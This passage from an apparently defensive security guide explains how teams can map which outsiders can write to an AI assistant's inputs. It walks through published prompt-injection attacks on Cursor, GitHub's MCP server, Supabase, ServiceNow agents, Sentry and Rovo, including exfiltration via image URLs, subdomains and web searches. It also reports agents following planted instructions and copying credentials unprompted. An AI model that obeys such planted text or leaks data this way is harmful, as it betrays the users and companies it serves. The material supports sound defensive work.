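| Contributors, such as employers posting job advertisements | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| Users, such as commenters | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

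Users account for 81 of the 285 affected hosts (28%), although their share of affected pages is very small. An operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages with one server setting, whereas a commenter usually affects one page at a time. The number of hosts is therefore more useful to a team deciding whether to include comments on its map.

Across all three data sources, about 70% of the instances were in places that browsers don't display, such as code comments, metadata and HTTP headers (sent by the server ahead of the page). The researchers' summary calls these places non-displayed HTML, although headers are separate from the HTML. Headers alone held 51% of all instances, so an assistant that never passes them to its model excludes about half of what the study found. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, only 5% of the instances in ordinary page elements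 were visible to a reader. Styling, such as tiny text or text that matches the background colour, hid 59%, and most of the rest had disappeared.

The largest group of these instructions tried to make AI systems produce garbage, and many others forbade reuse of the page or tried to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. The instructions also tended to stay up for a long time. An instruction was already present in 66% of the Internet Archive's year-old copies of affected pages.

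#### Trials on 13 models

The researchers then tested whether models follow such text. They randomly chose 100 distinct instructions, each on a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
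|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the hidden instructions most often, at a rate of 8.0% on plain text. The researchers think the rate differs between formats because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so it looks like part of the article. HTML and full responses were also too long for some models and caused many failed runs, in which the model could not follow the instruction. These failures don't explain the whole difference, since the snapshots had few failures and a rate of only 1.1%. But a snapshot of the displayed page may leave out some hidden text, which would also lower the rate.

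The plain-text rate may also understate how often models follow instructions that reach them. Extracted text omits HTTP headers, so if an instruction in the sample was only in a header, the model never received it in plain text, but the trial would still count as non-compliance. In six cases a model flagged the injected instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in an answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the instruction.

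The map's column for changes on the way should therefore state which format the model receives. A developer who switches from HTML to plain text to save tokens may remove instructions hidden in code comments and metadata, but may also make the remaining ones more effective.

#### What the count leaves out

The count is a lower limit for one kind of text because its phrase list misses instructions that are unusually worded, in most other languages, disguised or inside images. The list would also miss the restaurant recommendation that Zhang and colleagues planted in a snippet about Mexican food in Austin, which contained an ordinary false opinion and no instruction to disregard anything.

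Common Crawl would probably also miss an attack on one organisation, because the attacker could put it on a page that nothing links to, behind a login, or on a server that shows it only to a particular company's agent. Common Crawl also lacks most social media. An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would open one of the counted pages about every four months, but assistants don't open pages at random, and an attacker will choose a page that the target is likely to read.

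The trials covered only summaries. They did not test whether an agent with tools would send an email or change a record after reading a page, and Khodayari and colleagues caution that other tasks could be more or less susceptible. The low rates therefore don't justify leaving web pages out of a test of such an agent.

There is some evidence that malicious cases are increasing. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and reported in an April 2026 post that such cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It searched for known phrases, classified the matches with its Gemini model, and had people check the results. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and it saw little use of the methods that security researchers had published. The post doesn't give the counts behind the 32%, so the rise could be a handful of pages or several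 thousand. The scan also has many of the same blind spots, because it used the same archive and began with a phrase search.

### Recording web sources on the map

The team can record web text by domain, by page or by region of a page. One row per domain is enough if one organisation writes everything on it, as on a regulator's website with no comments or guest articles. If the domain has separate sections, such as a manufacturer's manuals and its customer forum, the team needs rows for pages or groups of pages.

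Some pages need to be divided further. Suppose the invented retailer's assistant reads a lamp manufacturer's product page to answer questions about bulbs:

| Region | Writers |
|---|---|
| Description and specifications | The manufacturer |
| Reviews and reviewers' names | The manufacturer's registered customers |
| Questions about the product | Anyone on the internet |
| Average rating | The website's code, as a number |
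| Metadata and code comments | The manufacturer and its web contractors |

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar division in which a language model labels the regions. The researchers ask the model to mark reviews, comments, usernames, uploaded images and anything else that users can edit, but not menus, buttons or average scores. Customers can influence an average score, but they can't write an instruction in it. The researchers then ask the model to check for regions it missed, which is sensible because usernames are as easy to overlook on a web page as in a support ticket.

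Dividing the page on the map helps protect the assistant only when code extracts the specifications and discards everything else. If the fetching tool passes the whole page to the model, anyone on the internet can still write to the context window by posting a question on the page. The extraction code needs a test that fails when the manufacturer redesigns its page, because the rule for finding the specifications could then start picking up reviews.

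#### When the whole web is writable

For many assistants, listing individual sites is pointless. This is true if the assistant uses general web search, because anyone can publish a page or comment on one that already ranks well, or if the model can open any address it chooses. In either case, the team should use a single row for web text and enter "anyone on the internet" as the possible author.

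The same entry applies to an assistant that opens links in the text it reads. A customer who emails the retailer a link chooses the page the assistant reads next, and may own that page. If the page contains malicious instructions, the email might still pass every filter because it contains only the link. The team should draw one arrow from the email to the fetching tool, labelled "chooses the address", and another from the web page to the context window. An approved list can block this path if code checks every address against it, including redirects.

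Even if the team treats the whole web as writable, some pages are more likely to reach the model than others. A page on an unknown domain may never appear in search results, while a comment on a popular thread might appear daily. The team can run its employees' common questions several times, record which pages the search returns, and mark those that outsiders can edit. This takes an afternoon and shows where an attacker could most easily start.

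#### An index of reviewed pages

A company can avoid the open web by having employees review a set of pages and letting the assistant search only those. Suppose the retailer chooses 200 pages on lamps and electrical safety. If its index contains the exact text that the employees reviewed, an outsider can no longer reach the assistant by publishing a new page or later editing an existing one. The map now lists as writers the people who could change those pages before the review, with the note "through review". They could include a customer whose comment the reviewer saw and let through.

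If the index stores only addresses and the assistant downloads each page when it needs it, the set of people who can write to the assistant's input hardly shrinks. It still includes everyone who can edit the 200 pages today and anyone who buys one of the domains after it expires. The two designs can look identical in a vendor's brochure, but the team can test which one it has. After the review, the team can change a harmless sentence on an indexed page the company owns, then ask the assistant about it without updating the index. If the answer includes the new sentence, the assistant reads the live page.

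Reviewed copies go out of date, so the company has to choose between old text and repeated reviews. If 5% of the retailer's 200 pages change each week, someone has to compare ten pages with their earlier versions, which is manageable. At 20,000 pages, the same rate means 1,000 comparisons a week, which is probably too many for careful review.

The team should also find out what the assistant does when the index has no good match. Some applications fall back to a general web search, which lets anyone on the internet write to the context window. An attacker can target this fallback by publishing pages on subjects that the 200 reviewed pages don't cover.

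## Ticket summarisers and agents that read tickets

Support tickets are an easier route for an outsider than an email store or a web page, because an employee or a program normally opens every ticket, while text planted in the other two has to be retrieved by a search. Tickets are also meant to contain requests, so an assistant told to deal with one can't ignore them all. It has to separate reasonable requests from those the customer has no right to make.

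### The fields of a ticket

The fields of a ticket differ in how they reach the model as well as in who writes them:

| Field | Who writes it | How it can reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The sender; staff can often edit it | In lists and search results, even if the model never opens the ticket |
| Body | The sender, and anyone whose message the sender forwards | In full or shortened, when a tool opens the ticket |
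| Display name | The sender of an email; the account holder on a portal | In a template that introduces the ticket |
| Attachments | The sender, or whoever made the file | File names with the ticket; contents only if a tool reads the file |
| Form values | The sender for free text; the form's owner for a drop-down list, if the server rejects other values | As labelled fields that look like system data |
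| Internal comments | Staff, other software, and anyone whose words staff paste | With the rest of the thread, unless the tool leaves them out |
| Synced records | Everyone who can write to the other system | In whichever fields the connector copies |

A ticket may contain text from outsiders other than the person who opened it. People copied on the email thread can reply later, and merging two tickets can put one customer's words in another customer's record. Even a ticket that an employee opened can therefore end up with an outsider's text in it.

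Outsiders can sometimes write the names of fields as well as their values, so a team that checks only the values would miss text planted in the names. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes an attack through the error tracker Sentry that planted text in the message field and in the names of context keys, which label the extra data in an error report.

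### Routes into internal systems

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that many companies automatically sync tickets into Jira from outside-facing products such as Zendesk, a help desk. Anyone who can email the support address can then write to Jira. Staff still tend to regard Jira tickets as internal, because developers use Jira to plan their own work. The copied ticket may also name the sync account as its creator, which makes it look more internal than the original.

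Portals can have the same effect. Cato Networks (2025), a network security company, describes a partner who can submit enhancement requests through Atlassian's service portal. An attacker takes over the partner's email account and submits a request containing instructions. When a product manager later uses an AI tool to reply, the tool adds a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake company page. Employees would then find the link in their backlog, presumably under a colleague's name.

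Outsiders can write to some internal records even when there is no customer-facing form. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from software, including code that runs in visitors' browsers. Those browsers need a key to send reports, so the key is in the website's source code, where anyone can copy it and use it to submit a report. The key doesn't give access to existing reports, which only the company's developers can open.

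The record of a rejected message can still carry an attack. In a test by the security startup Tenet, a Cloudflare firewall rule blocked a web request and logged its text word for word. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that an agent reviewing the log then followed instructions in that text and pointed the organisation's domain at the attacker. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

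### Displaying a summary and saving one

If a summariser only displays text to an employee, the main harm is a misleading summary. A customer might get the summary to include a false claim that a colleague has already approved a refund. The employee might then issue the refund, even though the model can't. A link to the original message helps, as does showing the order's approval status from the payment system next to the summary.

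The team should check that the summariser only displays text. PromptArmor found that Atlassian's assistant Rovo displayed images from URLs in the model's output. As in EchoLeak, loading such an image can send data to an attacker. A summariser that reads one ticket and outputs plain text can leak little, but one that also searches old tickets and displays images could pass one customer's details to another.

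If the summariser saves its summary in the ticket, later models will read it too. The comment now appears under the assistant's name, often among notes from staff, and a program that treats customers' messages with suspicion may accept it. Tenet demonstrated this with Seer, Sentry's own AI agent:

```
attacker's error report --> Seer --> proposed fix --> coding agent --> attacker's code runs
```

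Seer read a false report and proposed the fix in it as its own. The coding agent treated Seer's output as trusted and ran the attacker's code. This was a laboratory demonstration, and SecurityWeek gives no success rate for the Seer chain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to reflect how many of them use Cloudflare or Datadog (another product Tenet attacked), not how many have agents that read the affected logs.

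The help desk can store summaries in a separate field labelled "generated from customer text", which later tools can exclude. Otherwise, a tool that leaves out customers' messages to be safe will still pass their content to the model in summarised form.

### The confused-deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Computer scientists have used the term since the 1980s. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to update a billing file. A user who can't write to that file tells the compiler to save output there, and the compiler overwrites the file. The operating system allows this because it checks only whether the compiler has permission to write to the file.

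An agent that acts on tickets is in the same position as the compiler. The clearest example is a test by the security company AppOmni of the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for IT support. By default, these agents run with the permissions of the user who starts the conversation, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he submitted a ticket with instructions in the description field.

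An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent could not carry out the attacker's instructions alone, so it recruited a second agent that could read and update records. ServiceNow lets agents recruit others on the same team, and by default it puts agents deployed in the same place on one team. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly, because the administrator was allowed to do everything that the agents did. The attack succeeded even though the product's protection against prompt injection was on. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

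For a map, the team can work out how much each writer stands to gain. If P(agent) is the set of things the agent can do while reading the ticket, and P(w) is the set of things that writer class w can do directly, then

gap(w) = P(agent) \ P(w)

where \ means "in the first set but not in the second". For someone emailing the invented retailer, the gap includes looking up other people's orders and issuing refunds. For a support employee who can already do both, it may be almost empty.

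The entries have to name specific data. If Ana and Ben are both customers with permission to "read own orders", there seems to be no gap between their permissions. The entries "read Ana's orders" and "read Ben's orders" show the difference, and a message from Ben could expose Ana's orders if her agent reads it.

One way to shrink the gap is to give the agent a separate credential for each ticket, limited to that customer's records. The agent then can't compare the ticket with similar ones from other customers, which is a real loss for support staff. Some companies may accept this limit for tickets the agent handles alone, but let it search more widely when an employee is working with it.

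### Published demonstrations

#### Jira tickets and GitHub issues

Zenity Labs is the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents. It tested Cursor, an AI code editor, with a connection to Jira through an MCP server:

```
outside email --> Zendesk <--> Jira <--> Cursor <-- repository, local files

|

+--> web request --> attacker's server
```

A developer asked Cursor for help with a ticket. Cursor refused when the ticket openly asked for API keys, but when the ticket described the same secrets in harmless terms, it complied and found a login token in the code repository. Cursor could then send the token out in a web request or post it in a comment on the ticket. If the ticket syncs both ways with Zendesk, that comment could reach the customer whose email became the ticket.

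In a second test, a ticket led Cursor to dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer, even though the External-File Protection setting was on. The researcher had turned off Cursor's auto-run mode as a precaution, so Cursor prepared the web request but did not send it. The published demonstration starts from the Jira ticket and treats the email as a common way to create one, so a company that uses both products still has to test whether an email passes through its sync intact.

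Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) attributes the attack to combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, which it calls a toxic flow. Jira supplied only the text, and Cursor's built-in tools supplied the other two. Snyk admits that its own scanner, MCP-Scan, would have missed the attack because it checked only the MCP servers that users had added. An inventory that lists only MCP servers would also miss the built-in tools.

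Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one server. A developer has several private GitHub repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a bug by opening an "issue". An attacker opens an issue containing instructions, and the developer asks an agent to look at the open issues. The agent follows them, reads the private repositories and puts what it finds in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. In the demonstration, the agent published the names of private projects and the developer's salary and plan to move to South America.

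The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, a strong model for its time, in an application that asks the user to approve each tool call unless they have chosen to always allow them. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the server had no bug to exploit, because the agent worked through the user's account. PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* calls the attack a classic confused deputy. Invariant recommends limiting each session to one repository, which would have blocked this attack path, and sells a product that enforces such limits.

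#### A support table in a database

General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated a similar attack on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for applications (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). A customer submits a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent, and the application stores the ticket in a table. When a developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets, Cursor follows the customer's instructions. It reads a private table of access tokens and adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can see.

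The database had row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may read, but Cursor connected with a role that bypasses those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that the server doesn't bypass row-level security, which "remains fully enforced", but concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database enforced its rules and they exempt the role Cursor used. The map should record which role the agent's connection uses, because row-level security doesn't restrict an agent whose role is exempt.

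Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. Willison points out that this mode stops the agent from writing the tokens back to the ticket but not from reading them, so the agent could still leak them if it had a second tool that can open web addresses. Supabase also put warnings around query results and tried using a model to detect dangerous text. Supabase found that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and now advises customers never to connect agents to production data. Supabase knows of no customer who has lost data this way.

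#### Rovo and a file that could have been a ticket

In PromptArmor's attack on Rovo, the hidden instructions were in a file, not a ticket. The user uploaded the file before asking Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo added the text of tickets and documents to a web address and opened it, so the text appeared in the attacker's server logs. When the user reopened the chat later, it showed only suggested ticket updates.

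PromptArmor says that support tickets could carry the instructions too. This is plausible because Rovo reads tickets. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, also summarises a 2025 demonstration in which an attack using an outsider's ticket worked through Atlassian's MCP server. But a ticket may reach Rovo in a different form from an uploaded file, perhaps shortened or without its hidden formatting. On a map of Rovo, the exit is therefore labelled "documented", citing PromptArmor, while the arrow from the ticket to the exit is labelled "assumed" until somebody tests it.

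#### Error reports

An error report is a ticket filed by software. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use the public Sentry key to run a command on a developer's computer. The attacker sends a false error report containing the command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions. The command can read passwords and keys stored on the machine.

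Tenet reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, far higher than the rates in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, but those tests used a different model and different tasks. The developer's request may also explain some of the difference. Someone who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to run commands, so a command presented as the fix looks like part of the task. The agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data.

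Tenet's other figures are harder to interpret. It found 2,388 organisations with keys that let anyone send reports to their Sentry accounts, but this doesn't show how many of them have agents that read the reports. Accounts of the testing also differ. Tenet's post mentions over 100 agents in controlled testing, whereas Infosecurity Magazine refers to over 100 real-world targets and SiliconANGLE (2026) to over 100 enterprise environments. The 85% therefore can't be read as the share of companies at risk. According to CPO Magazine, it is unclear whether anyone has used the method in a real attack.

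### Whose problem it is

In each case, a security company published the attack and had something to sell:

| Case | What the discloser sells | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Jira and Cursor | Zenity Labs: security for AI agents | Cursor called it a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content |
| GitHub | Invariant Labs: rules and scanning for agents | GitHub later added filters to its server |
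| Supabase | General Analysis: AI security testing | Supabase accepted the risk, disputed some details and advised against using production data |
| ServiceNow | AppOmni: monitoring for ServiceNow agents | ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation |
| Rovo | PromptArmor: risk assessments of AI products | Atlassian opened a case on May 23, then sent nothing further in over two months |
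| Sentry | Tenet Security: protection for running agents | Sentry blocked one string and declined a deeper fix |

The timing shows the vendors' commercial interest. Tenet launched as a company about a week after publishing the Sentry attack, which it said only protection at the agent's runtime could stop. AppOmni (2025) announced its product for ServiceNow in the same month that The Hacker News (2025) covered AppOmni's finding. These interests are a good reason to doubt the success rates and counts, which nobody else has checked. There is less reason to doubt the data paths, because Cursor, Supabase, ServiceNow and Sentry each acknowledged the reported behaviour.

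The vendors and researchers disagree more about who should act. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, though CPO Magazine attributes the account of Sentry's position to the researchers. Invariant called the GitHub case an architectural issue that GitHub alone could not fix by patching its server. On that view, whoever builds the agent has to prevent the attack. In its reply, Cursor put the responsibility on users, who choose what to connect.

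GitHub has since shown that a server can do more than Invariant suggested. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories for passwords and keys, though this would probably not have caught the user's salary. In December, GitHub (2025) described two further measures. The server now strips some kinds of hidden text by default, and an optional lockdown mode stops the agent from receiving content in public repositories written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code). Lockdown mode covers issues, comments, pull requests and discussions, so it would have kept the attacker's issue from the agent in Invariant's demonstration.

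Lockdown works because GitHub knows who wrote each issue. Sentry can't do the same, since every browser sends reports with the same public key, and a false report can look exactly like a real crash. Sentry's claim is therefore convincing on the difficulty of keeping false reports out, but weaker on how reports are presented to an agent, because Sentry's server could presumably return outside text in a form that doesn't resemble Sentry's own advice. This might help only a little, because the agents also ignored warnings.

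Invariant's claim still holds for a project that wants its agent to read strangers' bug reports, because lockdown would hide the reports the agent is supposed to sort. Lockdown may also let through outside text that a trusted account has copied, such as customer messages filed as issues by a bot with push access.

Lockdown has also failed in practice. Docker Scout's *CVE 2026 48529* describes a flaw in servers with several users, which stored the first user's identity and access and applied them to everyone after that, so the server could treat an outsider's text as trusted. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* lists version 1.1.2 as the fix. A team that relies on lockdown can test it by opening a harmless marked issue from an account without push access, then asking about it as two different users in turn.

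### Recording tickets on the map

A customer can map the arrow from an outside writer to the agent without settling which company should remove that path. The vendor's reply belongs next to the arrow, with its date, because it helps predict how long the path will stay open. If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, no patch is coming, and the customer's own settings are the only protection. If the vendor has blocked one string, the team should assume that other wording still works.

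Cursor's advice to connect only servers with trusted content is reasonable, but a company can't follow it without a map of its data flows. A Jira server can look trustworthy even when a Zendesk sync copies text from outsiders into it. The team therefore needs to trace who can write to a server's content before it approves the connection.

For each agent that reads tickets, the team should record whose permissions it uses, which tools run without approval, and which other agents it can call. AppOmni advises making ServiceNow's agents ask before they change records or send email, and splitting them into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't call a more powerful one. But one system property, off by default, makes an agent run all its tools without approval when it is turned on and any one of them is allowed to run that way. An administrator who checked only the tool that updates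 records would see that it requires approval and might miss the property that overrides this.

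## Connecting writable inputs to data and actions

The team traces each writable input forward to the sinks it can reach and notes what data the model can read on the way, because a list of who can write to each input doesn't show what those people could achieve. For example, anyone with an email address can write to the invented retailer's knowledge store. This could lead to one confusing answer or hundreds of undeserved refunds, depending on which models read the store and what their output can do.

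### Kinds of sink

Most sinks belong to one of five kinds:

| Kind of sink | Example at the retailer | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown to a user | An answer on an employee's screen | The employee believes something false and acts on it |
| Rendered links and images | A picture in an answer, which the browser loads automatically | Company data leaves in the picture's address |
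| Outgoing messages | A reply to a customer | Data leaves, or customers get false promises in the company's name |
| Tool calls | A refund or a page request | Money, changed records, or data hidden in the tool's arguments |
| Writes to stores | A summary saved in the knowledge store | Influence over every model that later reads the store |

A tool that seems only to read can also be a sink, because the model writes its arguments. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, gives two examples from tests of browsers with built-in AI agents. In one, the agent tried to open a made-up subdomain of a permitted site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. Computers look up a site's name before they connect, so anyone who could see the unencrypted lookup could read the data. In the other, the agent searched Google for the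 data along with rare words, which the attacker could monitor through Google's statistics for site owners. The team should therefore list page requests and web searches as sinks even if the assistant can only open approved domains.

### The source/sink matrix

A source/sink matrix is a table of sources against sinks, with each cell showing what an attacker could achieve through that pair. Brauchler gives an example with four sources and three sinks. If text from account descriptions or a document store reaches replies to the user, the entry is "conversation poisoning". If it reaches the formatting that the interface displays, the entry is "conversation exfiltration", since formatting can include images that load from outside. If the user's own text reaches a program that writes internal settings, the entry is "excessive agency".

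Five of the twelve cells read "N/A", apparently for different reasons. Users who put false text in their own replies harm only themselves, while text from the document store presumably has no route to the settings. Labels such as "no gain" and "no route" would be better than "N/A", because different changes can make each entry wrong. A new connector can create a route, and "no gain" becomes false if someone else can supply the user's text, as with the links that filled in Rovo's chat box.

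The retailer now has three applications that use a model:

- The summariser reads closed tickets and can only write summaries. A nightly job copies them to the knowledge store.
- The reply drafter reads a new ticket, searches the knowledge store and can look up any order. It can send email and issue refunds of up to $100 without approval.
- The research assistant answers employees' questions. It searches the knowledge store and fetches web pages.

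In the retailer's matrix, each column heading lists the outsiders who can write to that source, as calculated earlier. Each cell gives the worst result if the model does what the attacker wants.

| Sink | Ticket text (email senders, customers) | Knowledge store (email senders, customers) | Web pages (anyone on the internet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser: saved summary | False statements enter the knowledge store | No route | No route |
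| Reply drafter: email | The attacker receives other customers' order details | Other customers receive false advice or a hostile link | No route |
| Reply drafter: refund | The attacker gets an undeserved refund | The drafter pays many refunds under a false policy | No route |
| Research assistant: answer | No direct route | An employee gets a false answer | An employee gets a false answer |
| Research assistant: page request | No direct route | Company data leaves in the page's address | Company data leaves in the page's address |

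The column headings matter as much as the cells. If the team had copied the headings from the knowledge store's access list, the middle one would name only a service account, and a reviewer might skip that column.

The refund row also depends on what the payment system checks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. The drafter's credential works for every order, so it can't show that an order belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. Ordinary code has to check who owns the order, and the cell should record whether it does so.

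### How a summary leads to a refund

On its own, the summariser looks harmless. It has no tools and can't contact anyone, and a bad summary costs nothing by itself. But the drafter looks up refund policy in the store that holds the summaries:

```
email --> ticket --> summariser --> knowledge store --> reply drafter --> refund
```

An attacker could email the retailer about a broken lamp and falsely claim that the retailer has agreed to a more generous refund policy. If the summary repeats the claim, the nightly job adds it to the knowledge store. A week later, the attacker sends an ordinary refund request. The drafter searches for the policy, finds the claim among the retailer's own documents and may pay the refund. Neither email needs to contain an instruction that a filter could catch.

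This route can cost more than a hostile ticket sent straight to the drafter, because it can also affect other customers' tickets. Suppose 5% of the retailer's 600 daily tickets, or 30, concern damaged goods. If the drafter retrieved and applied the false policy each time, it could pay out up to $3,000 a day, mostly to honest customers.

The team can find such routes by checking which sinks write to a source. For a large matrix, it can use two tables of ones and zeros. The first, M, has a row for each source and a column for each sink, with a 1 where text can pass from the source to the sink through one application. The second, F, has a row for each sink and a column for each source, with a 1 where the sink writes to the source. Each nonzero cell in the product MFM marks a route through two applications.

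For the retailer, with the sinks in the order of the matrix above, the ticket row of M is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the knowledge store row is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The only 1 in F connects saved summaries to the knowledge store. The ticket row of MFM is therefore (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), so tickets can reach all four sinks of the other two applications through a summary. This fills both cells marked "no direct route". A customer's email could influence which web pages the research assistant requests, although that assistant never reads a ticket.

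If the help desk also saves the drafter's replies in tickets, F gets another 1, and the team keeps multiplying by FM until no new cells fill. Employees can also add entries to F. For example, if they pasted the research assistant's answers into ticket notes, web pages would have a route to refunds.

### Three quick tests

A full matrix takes time, and a developer who proposes a new agent may want an answer the same day. Three short tests can provide that answer, but they check for different things.

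Brauchler calls his test "Models as Threat Actors". The team imagines that an attacker with the same inputs, tools and permissions has replaced each model, and asks what would happen. In a more precise version, the attacker takes over only when the model receives untrusted data.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them from the agent blocks this attack.

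Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from a similar problem, with the example of an email bot that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. The rule covers more than data theft. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), accessing sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing state or communicating externally (C). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, as Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains.

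The tests give these results for the retailer:

| Test | Summariser | Reply drafter | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by an attacker | Could write anything into the knowledge store | Could refund any order and email out any customer's data | Could mislead employees and send company data out |
| Lethal trifecta | Two of three, with no external communication | All three | All three |
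| Rule of Two | Two, or three if saving a summary counts as changing state | All three | All three |

All three tests flag the drafter and the research assistant. They differ on the summariser, which passes the trifecta test because it can't send data anywhere. That result is correct about data theft, but the harm here is lost money, so a team that used the trifecta as a general safety check would approve the summariser despite the risk.

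The Rule of Two could reveal the route to refunds, depending on how the team counts properties. Suppose the retailer removes personal details from tickets before the summariser reads them. The summariser then has only properties A and C. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces Meta's diagram, which labels any two properties "Safe". But the route to refunds is still open, because a false policy contains no personal details. The rule's wording makes a narrower claim than the diagram, saying only that the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection.

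The other two pairs can also cause harm. An agent with A and B can show an employee a false statement that the employee acts on. An agent with B and C can leak data without any attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks in workspaces that contained fake credentials. When a task asked for a report, summary or script that didn't need the credentials, the agents still copied them across a trust boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on which of five models they used. For one model, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% across kinds of route. The boundaries included those between tools and storage locations, so a copied credential had not necessarily reached an outsider.

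The replacement test catches the summariser as long as the team asks what happens to the attacker's text after the model writes it. The test also ignores how well the current model resists attack, so its result still holds after an upgrade. However, it doesn't rank its findings. It treats the summariser as if an attacker could choose every word of its output, when a real email sender might influence one sentence. The more precise version also skips models that read only trusted data, so it would miss the copied credentials in Li and colleagues' experiment.

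Two of the tests cover one agent or session at a time, so their results depend on what the team believes about the inputs. If the drafter answered questions using only the knowledge store and the team trusted that store, the drafter would have only properties B and C. The team needs to know who can write to the store before it can apply the Rule of Two.

### Trust-zone violations

Trail of Bits offers a more detailed vocabulary. It divides an AI browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It then names four unwanted movements of data between them. The retailer has equivalents of each:

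| Class | Movement | Equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The drafter reads a customer's ticket |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The drafter looks up an order |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes something on a website or in the browser | The summariser saves a summary, or the drafter issues a refund |
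| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The research assistant requests a page |

The lethal trifecta corresponds to the combination of the INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT classes. Trail of Bits also demonstrated attacks that need fewer classes. INJECTION alone made an agent give false answers about history and recommend an invented company. With REV_CTX_IN added, a web page made the agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled. Users who didn't notice might then type private information into it. An attacker could also use the same two classes to fill a user's browsing history with illegal sites.

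REV_CTX_IN is the useful addition to a matrix because it labels writes separately. The Rule of Two puts writes and outside communication under one letter, and the trifecta leaves out writes that send no data outside. The summariser combines INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, as the silent login did, so a reviewer who knows that example has a reason to check where the summaries go. The path to a refund uses this pair twice, once in the summariser and once in the drafter, and the team still has to link the two uses itself.

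The classes don't record who can write the data, so a ticket from a stranger and a policy written by one of four editors would both count as INJECTION if the team distrusted them. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and doesn't name the browsers, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers can't check whether a particular product is still affected.

It also proposes a restriction based on the rule that keeps websites apart in browsers. An agent that has read text from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read text from several sites could send no requests. This would close the research assistant's page-request sink once the assistant had read both a web page and the knowledge store. It would also stop the assistant from comparing two manufacturers' lamps, since the assistant couldn't open the second manufacturer's page after reading the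 first.

### Mapping with software

Software can do parts of this work by examining an agent's tools, its code or its logs.

#### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, describes a method called toxic flow analysis, which builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. Each tool has properties, such as how far to trust the text it returns, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The software then finds and scores sequences that would break security. For the drafter, it might flag a sequence that reads a ticket, looks up an order and sends an email.

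Software helps because there can be too many combinations of tools to check by hand. An agent with *n* tools has 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about a million for 20 tools, not counting the order in which it uses them. Most of these combinations are harmless, and many of the dangerous ones contain the same few tools.

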